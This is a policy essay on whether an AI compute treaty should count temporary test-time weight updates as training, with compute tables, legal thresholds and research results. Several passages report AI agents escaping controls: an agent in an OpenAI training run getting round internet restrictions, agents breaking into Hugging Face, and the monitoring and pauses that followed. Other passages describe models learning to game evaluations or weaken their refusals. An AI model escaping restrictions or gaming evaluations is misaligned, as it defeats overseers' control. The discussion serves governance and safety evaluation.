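A time limit alone would be easy to state but far too weak. At the speed given in the MIRI draft, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so a company could carry out a run at the draft's absolute limit and delete the result the same day. Some researchers' methods are even looser, resetting the weights only when the type of data changes. That may not happen for years, and it depends on someone's judgement of what counts as a new type.

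**What the operator must delete.** A system that overwrites its base weights could not restore them exactly by subtracting the update, because rounding errors would build up over many sessions. The clause therefore requires the operator to reload the declared copy. A stricter treaty might allow temporary updates only in adapters. Inspectors would have less to check, but the treaty would exclude methods that update the base weights in place, such as that of Feng and colleagues.

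A system can restore every weight and still retain the optimiser state, including its running averages. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly these averages fade. If an average keeps a fraction β of its old value at each step, an old influence halves after log 0.5 ÷ log β steps. Momentum commonly uses a β of 0.9, so the influence halves in about 7 steps. Many optimisers also average the squared gradients, commonly with a β of 0.999, which gives a half-life of about 690 steps. If a system kept that second average after training on the lawyer's contract and then took 128 steps for the next user, about 88 per cent of the contract's contribution to the average would remain. The average would not reveal anything about the contract to the next user, but it would affect the size of each update, so the second session would not be independent of the first.

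The clause does not apply to the lawyer's document, the transcript or the answers. Services with frozen models also store these, so requiring their deletion would be a data retention rule for the whole industry. If an operator later trained on them, that training would count. So would the periodic "sleep" phase that Chen and colleagues describe in some systems, in which a model moves what it has learned in context into its long-term weights.

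### Calling a training run temporary

A rule that exempts weight updates if they are later deleted gives operators a reason to describe their work as temporary. A company could run a large training job as one "session", use the resulting model for its most valuable work and then delete it. It could also keep the model and claim to have deleted it. Either way, it would avoid the approval that an honest competitor had to seek.

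The ceiling in condition (d) limits how much a company can gain from this. A session that exceeds 10¹⁹ FLOP counts as training whatever happens to the weights afterwards, so no company can use the exception for a large run. If a company lies about deletion instead, it gains at most 10¹⁹ FLOP of training each time, a thousandth of the Monitored Threshold. It would have to keep 1,000 such updates, each built on the last, to reach the point at which the draft requires approval. A lower ceiling requires more false resets, as the table shows:

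| Ceiling per session | Time on one H100 | Kept updates needed to reach 10²² FLOP | Kept updates needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 17 minutes | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3 hours | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 28 hours | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 12 days | 10 | 1,000 |

Each false reset gives inspectors another chance to detect cheating, if they can check resets at all. Without a ceiling on temporary updates, a single false reset could hide an entire training run.

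A low ceiling also excludes some legitimate work. A ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP easily covers the lawyer's contract, which needs about 3 per cent of it on the 70-billion-weight model and would need almost half on a model with a trillion weights. The scientific-discovery method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues would use about 11 times the ceiling. The method would still be legal, but its computation would count toward the operator's total, and the operator would need approval after about 93 problems. A research laboratory might accept that, but a company that sold the method to thousands of customers would find it a serious restriction.

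The ceiling could also rise with the size of the base model. The European Commission has used a relative limit for a different purpose. According to Afdideh and colleagues, its guidelines on general-purpose AI set a threshold for modifications at one-third of a model's original training computation. That fraction would be much too high here. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, it would be more than three times the level at which the MIRI draft bans post-training.

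A limit on computation cannot catch every significant change. Afdideh and colleagues cite an argument by Hacker and Holweg that such limits miss techniques that can substantially alter a model's behaviour with little computation, including methods that edit particular facts in it. A temporary update far below 10¹⁹ FLOP might likewise weaken the safeguards that a developer had trained into a model. The exception would not create this gap, because the MIRI draft already lets anyone make a small, permanent change of this kind without approval. Controlling such changes would require a rule based on what a model can do, regardless of how much computation went into changing it.

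## The view that a treaty should not turn on weight changes at all

Some proposals do not rely on weight changes. Legal scholars and evaluation researchers have suggested tracking what a system can do for as long as people use it, and European and Californian law already measure models by the total computation used to develop them. These approaches concern national regulation or technical testing, so applying them to a treaty between rival states is an extrapolation.

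### Thresholds fixed before release

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training computation to identify the models that need closer regulation. Wilf-Townsend argues that training computation becomes a less reliable proxy for capability once models can gain abilities in use, because it describes the model as it left the developer. Regulators would then struggle to tell which models deserve attention, and he thinks this "could be the nail in the coffin of model-based approaches to regulation". He is concerned about what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, as with an insurance tool that learns to discriminate.

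Rules aimed at companies would also work less well if users permanently changed their own copies of a model. Some commentators favour "entity-based" regulation, which governs a developer's policies and practices instead of its individual models. This works best while the developer controls what the model becomes, and users' changes would shift much of that control to people who know far less about testing a model for dangerous behaviour.

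Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, for regulators to examine individual users' versions of a model, or for limits on how developers let models change. He is mostly predicting, and he warns that individual monitoring could threaten privacy. He also acknowledges that continual learning may never arrive, or may be benign.

His argument is strong against a threshold that regulators check only once. It is weaker against a persistence rule, which would still count persistent weight updates made after release.

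### Evaluating a system that keeps changing

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the testing problem in more detail using CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users. Over six months, it might learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also learn to refuse less often. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so a model that learns to satisfy users would gradually give way more. The test report would then no longer describe CodeBot accurately, even though nobody had attacked it.

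The Initiative suggests several responses. Regulators could require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version they tested, and retest it if it drifts further. They could demand logs of what the model learned, or have developers confine learning to one part of the model and keep safety behaviour in another. They could also replace one-time approval with constant oversight. The Initiative concedes that none of these proposals is fully developed.

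Under a drift limit, unlike a persistence rule, a system could keep what it learned from the lawyer's contract without that counting as training, as long as the total change stayed small. The change is hard to measure in a useful way. Inspectors could compare two sets of weights quickly, but a small change in weights can remove a safeguard, while a much larger one may have no effect that matters. Measuring the change in behaviour would mean running the tests again, which a drift limit is meant to avoid.

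Pacchiardi and colleagues also object to testing an AI system as if it were a finished object, and they count as learning several things that involve no weight change. They sort systems by where the learning takes place, using "CL" for continual learning:

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Not applicable | A model that handles each input separately |
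| CL1, in-context | Information built up within a session | Until the session ends | A chatbot that uses earlier messages |
| CL2, storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | Memory features, saved agent skills |
| CL3, parameter-based | The weights | Across sessions | A model that updates its weights from use |

A temporary update does not fit neatly at any level. It changes parameters, as at CL3, but ends with the session, as at CL1.

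The cases in the middle of the table pose a problem for any treaty based on weights. If the lawyer's assistant writes itself a note about how this client's contracts usually conflict, and loads the note at the start of every later session, the system has learned something lasting without any change to its weights. Neither the MIRI definition of training nor a persistence rule would count this as training.

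The Oxford Initiative nevertheless gives a reason for treating weights differently from stored documents. A developer can delete a harmful document from a data store, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. This concern applies mainly to persistent updates, since a reset removes temporary ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how a system's abilities and tendencies change as it accumulates experience. Before release, evaluators would put the system through long simulated interactions, some of them hostile, and pause its learning at intervals to test it. They would then use the results to train a monitor to forecast how a deployed copy is likely to develop. The researchers propose forecasting because they consider full re-testing after every update infeasible.

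They also explain how the forecasts could fail. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state or input grow exponentially, as they do in weather, so prediction fails beyond a certain horizon. A system might also settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, and tests that began in one region would then reveal nothing about the others. One demonstration is enough to prove that either problem exists, but showing that a system has neither is much harder.

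Resets would make evaluation by trajectory easier. If a system takes one gradient step per thousand tokens, a 10,000-token document produces ten steps, and evaluators can begin every test from the same base weights. Without resets, a service that handled 100 million such documents a day would accumulate a billion steps a day. Forecasting ten steps from a known starting point looks far more feasible than forecasting a billion, so evaluation by trajectory might work best alongside a persistence rule.

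### Adding up the computation

Cumulative computation is the main alternative measure already in law. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, counts the computation used for methods intended to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Read alone, that wording would exclude computation used for learning after release.

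The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a broader approach, under which providers should generally count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", especially any that directly contributes to parameter updates. The Commission treats all of a provider's development of a model after the main pre-training run begins, including work after release, as part of one lifecycle. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold should track its computation throughout that lifecycle, in case the total crosses it. A company that kept training a released model on its users' data would therefore probably have to count the extra computation.

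Temporary updates are harder to classify. The Commission counts some discarded work. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the ten. A failed experiment does not count if its only benefit is what people learned from it. The test seems to be whether the computation improved the model that remains. By that test, an update for the lawyer's contract would not count, since the operator deletes it when the session ends. But the update is also computation that directly changes parameters, which the Commission says to include. Its lists of what to include and exclude do not cover such a case. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

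California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Under *California SB 53* (2025), the total covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. The law sets no cut-off at deployment, so training after release counts. One small update for one session is probably not a "material" modification, but the law does not specify how to treat a hundred million of them. The total also seems to exclude changes that users make to their own copies, since the developer does not apply them. Anyone who counts cumulative computation therefore still has to decide how to treat updates that are later discarded.

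If both laws did cover temporary updates, a service that made 100 million of them a day would use 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP daily, by the earlier estimate, and would reach the European threshold within six days and the Californian one within two months. The provider would then have to notify the Commission, assess risks and publish documents, but it could go on operating. Under the MIRI draft, a service that crossed the limits would have to stop, so counting too much compute would do much more harm there than in a transparency law.

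A treaty could go further and count all computation, whatever it does to the weights. The Commission gives a formula for estimating training computation from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they run, H is their peak speed and U is the share of that speed they achieve. The formula does not depend on whether the chips are used for training. The 100-million-query service needs roughly 20,000 H100s for its updates, and those chips would add as much to the total if they were kept equally busy answering questions with a frozen model.

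Counting all computation, whether or not weights change, would treat similar activities alike. The update on a 10,000-token document uses about as much computation as a frozen 70-billion-weight model would need to write 120,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, yet only the update involves training in the MIRI sense. However, a running total of all computation grows with the number of customers. The frozen version of the 100-million-query service would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week just by reading documents, and this is the kind of ordinary use that Scher and colleagues want to leave alone. A limit on each request would avoid that result, but it would restrict inference directly, which governments and companies would probably resist more than a limit on training.

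### When running the model is the danger

Scher and colleagues accept part of this view. They would extend controls to inference once a trained AI could cause catastrophic harm that way, or could substantially automate AI development, since it might then find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. A model could meet either condition without any change to its weights. Scher and colleagues also see early signs that progress may come to depend less on large training runs, citing OpenAI's o-series models, which began a trend of spending more computation on inference.

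In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference without tools seems to have fallen outside the pause. The scope depended on how capable a model was and, for inference, on whether it could use tools, so OpenAI did not need to ask whether a model's weights were changing.

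OpenAI's measures earlier in the year drew the line in different places. After its agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July, it paused inference with frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. Its August pause did follow the boundary between training and inference. It halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

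OpenAI's monitoring rule does not depend on weight changes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI extended it to all tool-using inference by the newer Astra after concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities.

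OpenAI made these decisions about its own computers, and its immediate worry was agents escaping their controls, so they are weak evidence about what two hostile governments could agree on. But a treaty that regulated only persistent weight changes would not have covered the tool-using inference that OpenAI thought risky enough to stop.

### Why capability is hard to write into a treaty

Supporters of a weight-based rule can reply that a capability rule would be better aimed but much harder to write down and check. The European Commission considers it infeasible to list precisely the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, so it uses computation, an "imperfect proxy" that providers can estimate fairly easily. The AI Act does have a legal category for high-impact capabilities, but it defines them as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission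 expects that level to change over time. A treaty meant to stop progress at some point would need a fixed level, and the United States and China would have to agree on the tests for it.

California has similar priorities. From 2027, its Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can know before training or deployment that the law will apply, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Computation meets these criteria reasonably well, but an ability that appears only after months of use meets them poorly because nobody can know about it in advance.

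Continuous monitoring would also require much more access. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects that auditors would need ongoing access to a system's training data, update process and current weights. The training data would include users' documents, so American and Chinese inspectors might see contracts from law firms in each other's countries. Weights are even more sensitive, because a government that copied them would have the model. Scher and colleagues already list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own plan.

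Testing can also change the system being tested. The Initiative warns that a model that learns during evaluation may learn to pass evaluations instead of becoming safer. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it, but they would need custody of the copy, and the developer would have to trust them with it.

Monitoring would be a considerable burden even if the governments trusted each other. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20 per cent to the inference computation it covers. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the same proportion applied to the updates of the 100-million-query service, monitoring them would occupy roughly 4,000 more H100s. Two governments would also have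 to agree on who reads the alerts and who can order a pause.

Governments might be unable to monitor some of the models. Wilf-Townsend points out that individual versions could run on users' own computers instead of the developer's servers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if it worked.

These objections are much weaker if a model that is dangerous through inference already exists, because governments would then need intrusive controls on inference however the treaty defined training. If no such model exists, the EU's arrangement offers a partial compromise. The EU presumes that a model above a computation threshold belongs in its stricter category, but the provider can try to rebut this with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in that category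 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A treaty could similarly use computation and persistent weight updates to decide which systems inspectors test, without monitoring all of them continuously. The power to add models below the threshold would be the hardest part to copy, because the United States and China could each veto decisions about their own models.

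## Does a temporary update add capability that matters?

A persistence rule would regulate temporary updates as inference. That is safe only if a temporary update makes a model little more capable than using the same computation another way would. A treaty that allows inference already allows a frozen model to write thousands of tokens of reasoning, or to attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. The useful comparison is therefore between an updated model and a frozen one given the same amount of computation, but only some published experiments include it.

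Researchers use temporary updates to help a model absorb a text too long for it to handle well, to tune a model to one question, and to search for the solution to one hard problem.

### Absorbing a long text

End-to-end test-time training, a method from Tandon and colleagues, compresses a text into the last quarter of the network's layers as the model reads, and starts each new text from the base weights. In their tests on models with 3 billion weights, the method gained as much from longer contexts as a transformer with full attention did, and ran 2.7 times faster on 128,000 tokens. The benefit in these tests was mostly speed, since the transformer used the text equally well.

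Feng and colleagues leave attention in place and add temporary learning to it. Their system reads a text in chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens. It processes each chunk with the current version of one matrix in the MLP block, then updates the matrix before moving on:

W ← W + η VᵀZ

Here Z holds the block's activations for the chunk, and V is a target built from the tokens that follow. If the lawyer's contract sets the penalty rate at 8 per cent on page 10, the update strengthens the link between "penalty rate" and "8", which helps the model when the phrase appears again on page 250. The system resets the matrix at the end of each document.

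The researchers gave a 4-billion-weight model from Alibaba's open Qwen family about 35 billion tokens of further training, once with the updates and once without. They then ran RULER, a set of synthetic tests of finding facts, tracking variables and picking out frequent words in long texts. At 128,000 tokens, the model scored 77.0 per cent with the updates and 74.8 per cent without them. The updates added 4.4 points at 64,000 tokens but slightly lowered the score at 4,000. Models with 8 and 14 billion weights gained 2.1 and 2.7 points at 64,000 tokens. The updates barely slowed the model or increased its memory use.

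YaRN, which changes no weights, helped the largest of these models much more than temporary updates did. It rescales the information about each token's position so that a model can handle longer texts than it saw in training. It raised the frozen 14-billion-weight model's score from 67.9 to 81.3 per cent at 64,000 tokens, and temporary updates then added another 1.2 points.

Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, keep the same matrix as the fast weights but change what the update stores. Their method, TTT-NTP, works on one prompt at a time:

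1. The model reads the prompt once, and the system records the activations X at each adapted layer, for at most the last 8,192 tokens.
2. For each token, the system takes as its target the same layer's state at the next token, passed through a small matrix learned in advance. These targets form Y.
3. It solves for the change ΔW that minimises ‖Y − (W + ΔW)X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖². The last term keeps the change small.
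4. It adds a scaled version of ΔW to the matrix, the model writes its answer, and the system restores the original matrix.

Step 3 has an exact solution, so the system takes no gradient steps when it answers. The MIRI definition of training would probably still cover the system, because that definition includes search and learning methods that do not use gradients. A treaty that mentioned only gradients would not cover it.

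TTT-NTP also needs further training first, between 0.1 and 2 billion tokens depending on the model. The researchers compared it with the released model, with a frozen model that had received the same further training, and with the In-Place method of Feng and colleagues. These are average RULER scores over contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens:

| Model | As released | Further training, frozen | Further training, In-Place | Further training, TTT-NTP |
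|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B gains 3.9 points over the released model but 9.8 points over the frozen model with the same training, because that training made the frozen model worse. For a treaty, the released model is the better baseline, since an operator could have kept using it. All four models gain between 2.9 and 4.1 points over their released versions.

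Much of the apparent contradiction between the In-Place results and the original paper comes from the baseline. Feng and colleagues compared their method only with an equally trained frozen model. Against that baseline, Ouyang and colleagues also found a gain of 1.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, but small losses on the other three models. They also used far less preparatory training, so their test may not show the older method at its best.

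They also used 215 medium-length questions from LongBench-v2, a multiple-choice test on real documents. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 25.6 to 31.2 per cent with the update, or 12 more correct answers. Random guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent, so the released model gained almost nothing useful from the documents and the updated one gained only a little.

The preparation matters for a treaty because it is persistent. By the earlier rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per weight per token, 35 billion tokens of further training would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP on a 4-billion-weight model, well below the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold of 10²². On a trillion-weight model it would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the level at which the draft bans post-training. So a developer could not use this recipe to add the In-Place method to an existing frontier-sized model, even if the treaty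 exempted the temporary updates themselves. TTT-NTP's largest training budget, 2 billion tokens, would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP on the trillion-weight model, which would need approval but would not be banned.

### Tuning a model to one question

Some methods need no preparation, so a cap on training would not limit them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example for language models. The researchers made many altered versions of the few solved examples that come with each abstract visual puzzle, then briefly trained an adapter on them before the model answered. An 8-billion-weight model reached 53 per cent on a public set of such puzzles, up to six times the accuracy of fine-tuned models without the extra step.

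**Query-only updates.** Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, looked at why models overlook facts in long texts. In a transformer, each token sends out a query, which the attention mechanism compares with the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much weight each one gets. If the relevant token outscores every other token by a margin γ in a text of T tokens, its share of the attention is

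1 ÷ (1 + (T − 1)e^(−γ))

A margin of 6.9 gives the right clause half of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only about 1 per cent in a text of 100,000. To get half in the longer text, the clause would need a margin of 11.5. Bansal and colleagues call this problem score dilution. They argue that writing out more reasoning does little to fix it, because the model produces every extra token with the same attention weights that missed the clause.

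Bansal and colleagues estimate that updating all the weights once on 100,000 tokens of text takes about as much computation as generating 120,000 tokens. This is lower than the earlier rule of thumb suggests, because their estimate also counts the computation each generated token needs to attend to the whole text. Each full update would also make the stored keys and values out of date, so the model would have to process the text again before the next step.

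Their method avoids this by changing only the matrices that produce queries. The model reads the text once and keeps the resulting keys and values. The system then picks a random span of 128 tokens, measures how well the model predicts each next token, and adjusts the query matrices. It does this 32 times before the model answers. The published algorithm doesn't reset the matrices afterward, so an operator who wanted a temporary update would have to add that step.

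Bansal and colleagues compared this with a frozen model that answers directly, and with one that first writes 8,192 tokens of reasoning, which they calculate as the same amount of computation. These are the average scores on LongBench-v2 for Qwen3 models of four sizes, with the last row averaged here from six category scores:

| Weights | Frozen, answers directly | Frozen, reasons first | Query-only updates |
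|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.1 |
| 4 billion | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
| 8 billion | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| 32 billion | 39.6 | 54.2 | 60.5 |

This is the clearest evidence that a temporarily updated model can do more than a frozen one with the same amount of compute. The update beat reasoning by 8.6 points on the smallest model and by 6 to 7 points on the other three, including the one with 32 billion weights. The updated 4-billion-weight model scored below the frozen 8-billion-weight one, and the updated 8-billion-weight model scored below the frozen 32-billion-weight one. On this benchmark, the update helped very roughly as much as doubling the model's size.

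The comparison may even understate the advantage. According to an appendix on running times, the updates take only as much computation as 85 to 1,365 reasoning tokens on the 4-billion-weight model, depending on the length of the text. If those figures are right, the frozen model in the main comparison was given more computation than the updated one. The updates took about 14 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip, after the model had spent 234 seconds reading a text of 128,000 tokens.

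There are also reasons for caution. The researchers chose the learning rate for each dataset using part of the validation data, and ran each configuration once. Their proof that the update shifts attention towards the relevant token assumes a loss that identifies that token, but the method trains on random spans, with no information about which token is relevant.

In one synthetic test, the model had to find an error in a bank's transaction log. Reasoning worked better than temporary updates on short logs but worse on long ones. On logs of 512 tokens, the frozen 4-billion-weight model with reasoning scored 36 per cent, and the updated model scored 28 per cent. On logs of about 9,600 tokens, the frozen model with reasoning scored 1 per cent, and the updated model scored 8.4 per cent.

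Ouyang and colleagues could not reproduce gains of this size. When they applied query-only updates to their four models, the average RULER score rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on three and fell by 4.7 on Mistral-7B. They used a different benchmark, one fixed learning rate, and models without post-training, so the two results do not directly conflict. Still, the results suggest that the method needs careful tuning.

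*Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes QueST, a method in which a model writes its own training data. Given a question, the model generates five similar problems with solutions. QueST then trains a rank-16 adapter on those solutions for ten steps, or forty for the hardest competition problems, and the adapted model answers the original question. QueST resets the parameters for every new question.

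On seven mathematics benchmarks, QueST raised the average scores of six models with 3 to 8 billion weights by 5.8 to 7.2 points. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, it raised one 4-billion-weight model's score from 22 to 47 per cent. Two earlier methods that update weights at test time changed the mathematics averages by at most 2.1 points, up or down. One trains the model to make more confident predictions, and the other trains it to assign the input a higher probability.

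Most of the improvement seems to come from the practice problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the released Qwen3-4B-Base model scored 53.4 per cent. It scored 66.6 per cent with the five practice problems but no weight update, and 68.6 per cent with the update. A frozen model could therefore get about 13 of the 15 percentage points by writing similar problems before answering, and the weight update added only 2 points, or 10 questions.

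Song and colleagues also compared QueST with a frozen model that answers up to 64 times and takes the most common answer. QueST scored higher with far fewer tokens, but token counts are a poor measure of computation here. According to the settings in their appendix, each of QueST's ten steps trains on four solutions, and training on a token takes about three times the computation of generating it. If the practice solutions are about as long as the answers, the training takes as much computation as generating roughly 120 solutions, which is more than the 64 attempts need. Song and colleagues also turned off their Qwen3 models' built-in reasoning to isolate the effect of the updates, so the results don't show whether QueST beats a frozen model that is allowed to reason at length.

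The practice problems can also mislead the model. On one geometry question, the adapted model flagged a cosine value it had calculated as impossible, but it repeated the same calculation several times and gave a wrong answer. Song and colleagues think this happened because it had practised only on successful solutions, with no examples of finding and correcting an error.

### Searching for one solution

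Query-only updates and QueST train for seconds or minutes. The scientific-discovery method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues uses reinforcement learning to train for much longer on one problem. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts and a computer scores them, for example by how fast a program runs. The system then updates the adapter to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method starts each new problem from the base model.

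The researchers used an open model with about 120 billion weights. They reported new best results on nearly all the problems they tried in mathematics, GPU programming, algorithm design and biology, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Some of their GPU programs ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. Earlier records on these problems had required closed frontier models, so temporary training let a weaker, freely available model overtake stronger ones on narrow tasks. Of these results, this is the most worrying for a rule based on persistence.

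The method generates 25,600 attempts and trains on all of them. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so a frozen model could use the same computation to make about 100,000 attempts. It could also see its best earlier attempts in the prompt and try to improve on them. This kind of search can work very well and had set some of the records that Yuksekgonul and colleagues broke. The remaining advantage of weight updates is that the model can learn from thousands of attempts that would never fit into a prompt.

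The method works only when an automatic score can distinguish a good attempt from a slightly better one. A computer can score the speed of a program this way, but not the quality of a legal argument or a political strategy. Many dangerous tasks have no such score, or an operator could get one only through slow physical experiments. Some software tasks do have one, because a computer can check whether a program works.

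### When the answer outlives the weights

Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted the solutions, so they did not need to keep their trained adapters. A company could train a model for a day on one problem, obtain a proof or a piece of code, and delete every changed weight. It would comply with a persistence rule and still have what it wanted from the training, which makes this the hardest case for such a rule.

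A temporary update that helps a lawyer with one contract does nothing for the next customer, but one that produces a faster GPU program helps everyone who runs that program, for as long as they use it. If a company used such a program to train AI models, the training would cost less, and the company could build a stronger model within the same limit on hardware. The temporary update would then have contributed to a permanent gain in capability, even though the updated weights were not kept.

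A supporter of the persistence rule can reply that when a frozen model writes a proof or finds a flaw in a program, the result is just as permanent, and the MIRI draft does not count that as training. If a treaty regulated temporary updates because the resulting answers last, it would have to regulate all inference for the same reason.

I think this reply is right but incomplete, because the question then becomes how good the answers are. If the updated model finds only what a frozen model would have found with the same compute, it doesn't matter that the answer survives. But if it finds solutions that no frozen model could reach, the treaty would exempt a source of new capability, and deleting the weights would not remove that capability.

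The sample clause in the earlier section would not exempt the long searches, because one run of the discovery method exceeds the clause's ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP. Smaller updates would stay exempt. For example, QueST's ten steps would take at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling, even on a model with a trillion weights.

A limit on computation therefore works here only if dangerous solutions usually need long searches. The MIRI draft also restricts research on major improvements in the efficiency of AI training. Those restrictions would apply to a better training algorithm whether a person, a frozen model or a temporarily trained model found it, but not to an exploit for a piece of software. Controlling exploits would take rules about what a model may be used for, as it does with frozen models.

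### Do safeguards hold during an update?

Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests, and a temporary update could weaken that training until the weights are reset. The user chooses the text the model trains on and so can influence the weights, which is not possible with a frozen model. The reset would keep any damage from reaching the next user, but it would not undo a harmful answer the model had already given.

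Experiments designed to measure accuracy provide little evidence about whether temporary updates weaken a model's refusals. Feng et al. and Ouyang et al. mostly used base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse, so there was little refusal behavior to weaken. Bansal et al. and Song et al. used models with that training, but tested them on documents, mathematics and science, where a model has no reason to refuse.

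The closest thing to a safety check is a test of general ability. Ouyang and colleagues gave their models standard questions on common sense and general knowledge, and each model's average score changed by less than one point. They describe these as tests of the trained model, which suggests that the scores reflect the persistent preparation more than the temporary update. They recommend wider evaluation, including of factual accuracy and robustness, before anyone uses the method where mistakes would have serious consequences.

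In another of their experiments, they left out the part of the calculation that stops common patterns in the text from dominating the update, and Llama-3.1-8B's average score on RULER fell from 55.8 to 12.6 per cent. The system restored the original matrix after each question, so the damage lasted for only one answer. The experiment measured accuracy, and a change that ruins a model's ability to find facts does not necessarily make it more willing to help with harmful requests. But the result does show that evaluators cannot assume an update is harmless because it is small, fast and temporary.

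Evaluators could test directly, without much difficulty, whether temporary updates weaken a model's safeguards. They could take a model that reliably refuses a set of harmful requests, run the update procedure on many kinds of text, and repeat the requests before the weights are reset. The texts should include some written to weaken the safeguards, as well as ordinary contracts and homework. As a control, evaluators should give the frozen model the same texts in its prompt, because a long prompt can weaken a model's refusals without any weight update. Only the difference between the two results would count against temporary updates.

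### What would settle the question

Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, though the query-only method was tested on models of up to 32 billion and the discovery method on models of up to about 120 billion. A treaty is concerned mainly with the largest models, and gains on small models may not carry over to them. A larger model might already find the clause on page 10 without help, leaving an update little to improve. But it can also write better practice problems and make better attempts, so it might learn more from each update. The query-only method's advantage over reasoning stayed at around 6 points from 4 to 32 billion weights, which fits neither prediction well.

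A convincing experiment would use a frontier model and let the frozen version reason for as long as was useful, up to the same total computation as the updated version. It would measure computation in FLOP rather than tokens, so that the gradients were counted, and repeat each test several times. The tasks should include long ones, such as finding and fixing faults in a large program, as well as questions about documents. Researchers should also report how much each method gains from extra text in the prompt and how much from changing the weights, as Song and colleagues did on MATH500.

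The result would be most useful to treaty negotiators if researchers expressed it as an equivalent amount of training. Suppose a temporary update made a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform as well as a frozen model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP when both used the same computation to answer. Exempting temporary updates would then weaken the draft's absolute limit tenfold and permit the capability it was meant to rule out. If the update were equivalent to only 1.2 times as much training, negotiators could allow for it by setting the threshold slightly lower.

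The equivalent could differ greatly between tasks. An update might help very little on general questions but a great deal on problems that can be scored automatically, where the discovery method has done best. If so, negotiators would have reason to exempt short updates for ordinary users, and to count long searches on a single problem as training even when the operator deletes the updated weights afterward.

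## When does a temporary update become persistent?

A treaty that exempts short-lived updates would have to set a limit on how long they can last. The technology has no natural cutoff, because an operator can keep a changed weight for a few words of text, an afternoon, or as long as the product exists, and existing systems cover most of that range.

### From one token to every user

The shortest-lived changes fade within a few dozen tokens. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, proposed weights that change more slowly than a network's activity but much faster than its ordinary weights, as a store for temporary memories. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) gives their update rule:

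A(t) = λA(t − 1) + ηh(t)h(t)ᵀ

Here A is the matrix of fast weights, h(t) is the network's internal state at token t, and λ is a decay factor below 1. If λ is 0.95, a token's influence halves after about 14 tokens and falls below 1 per cent after 90.

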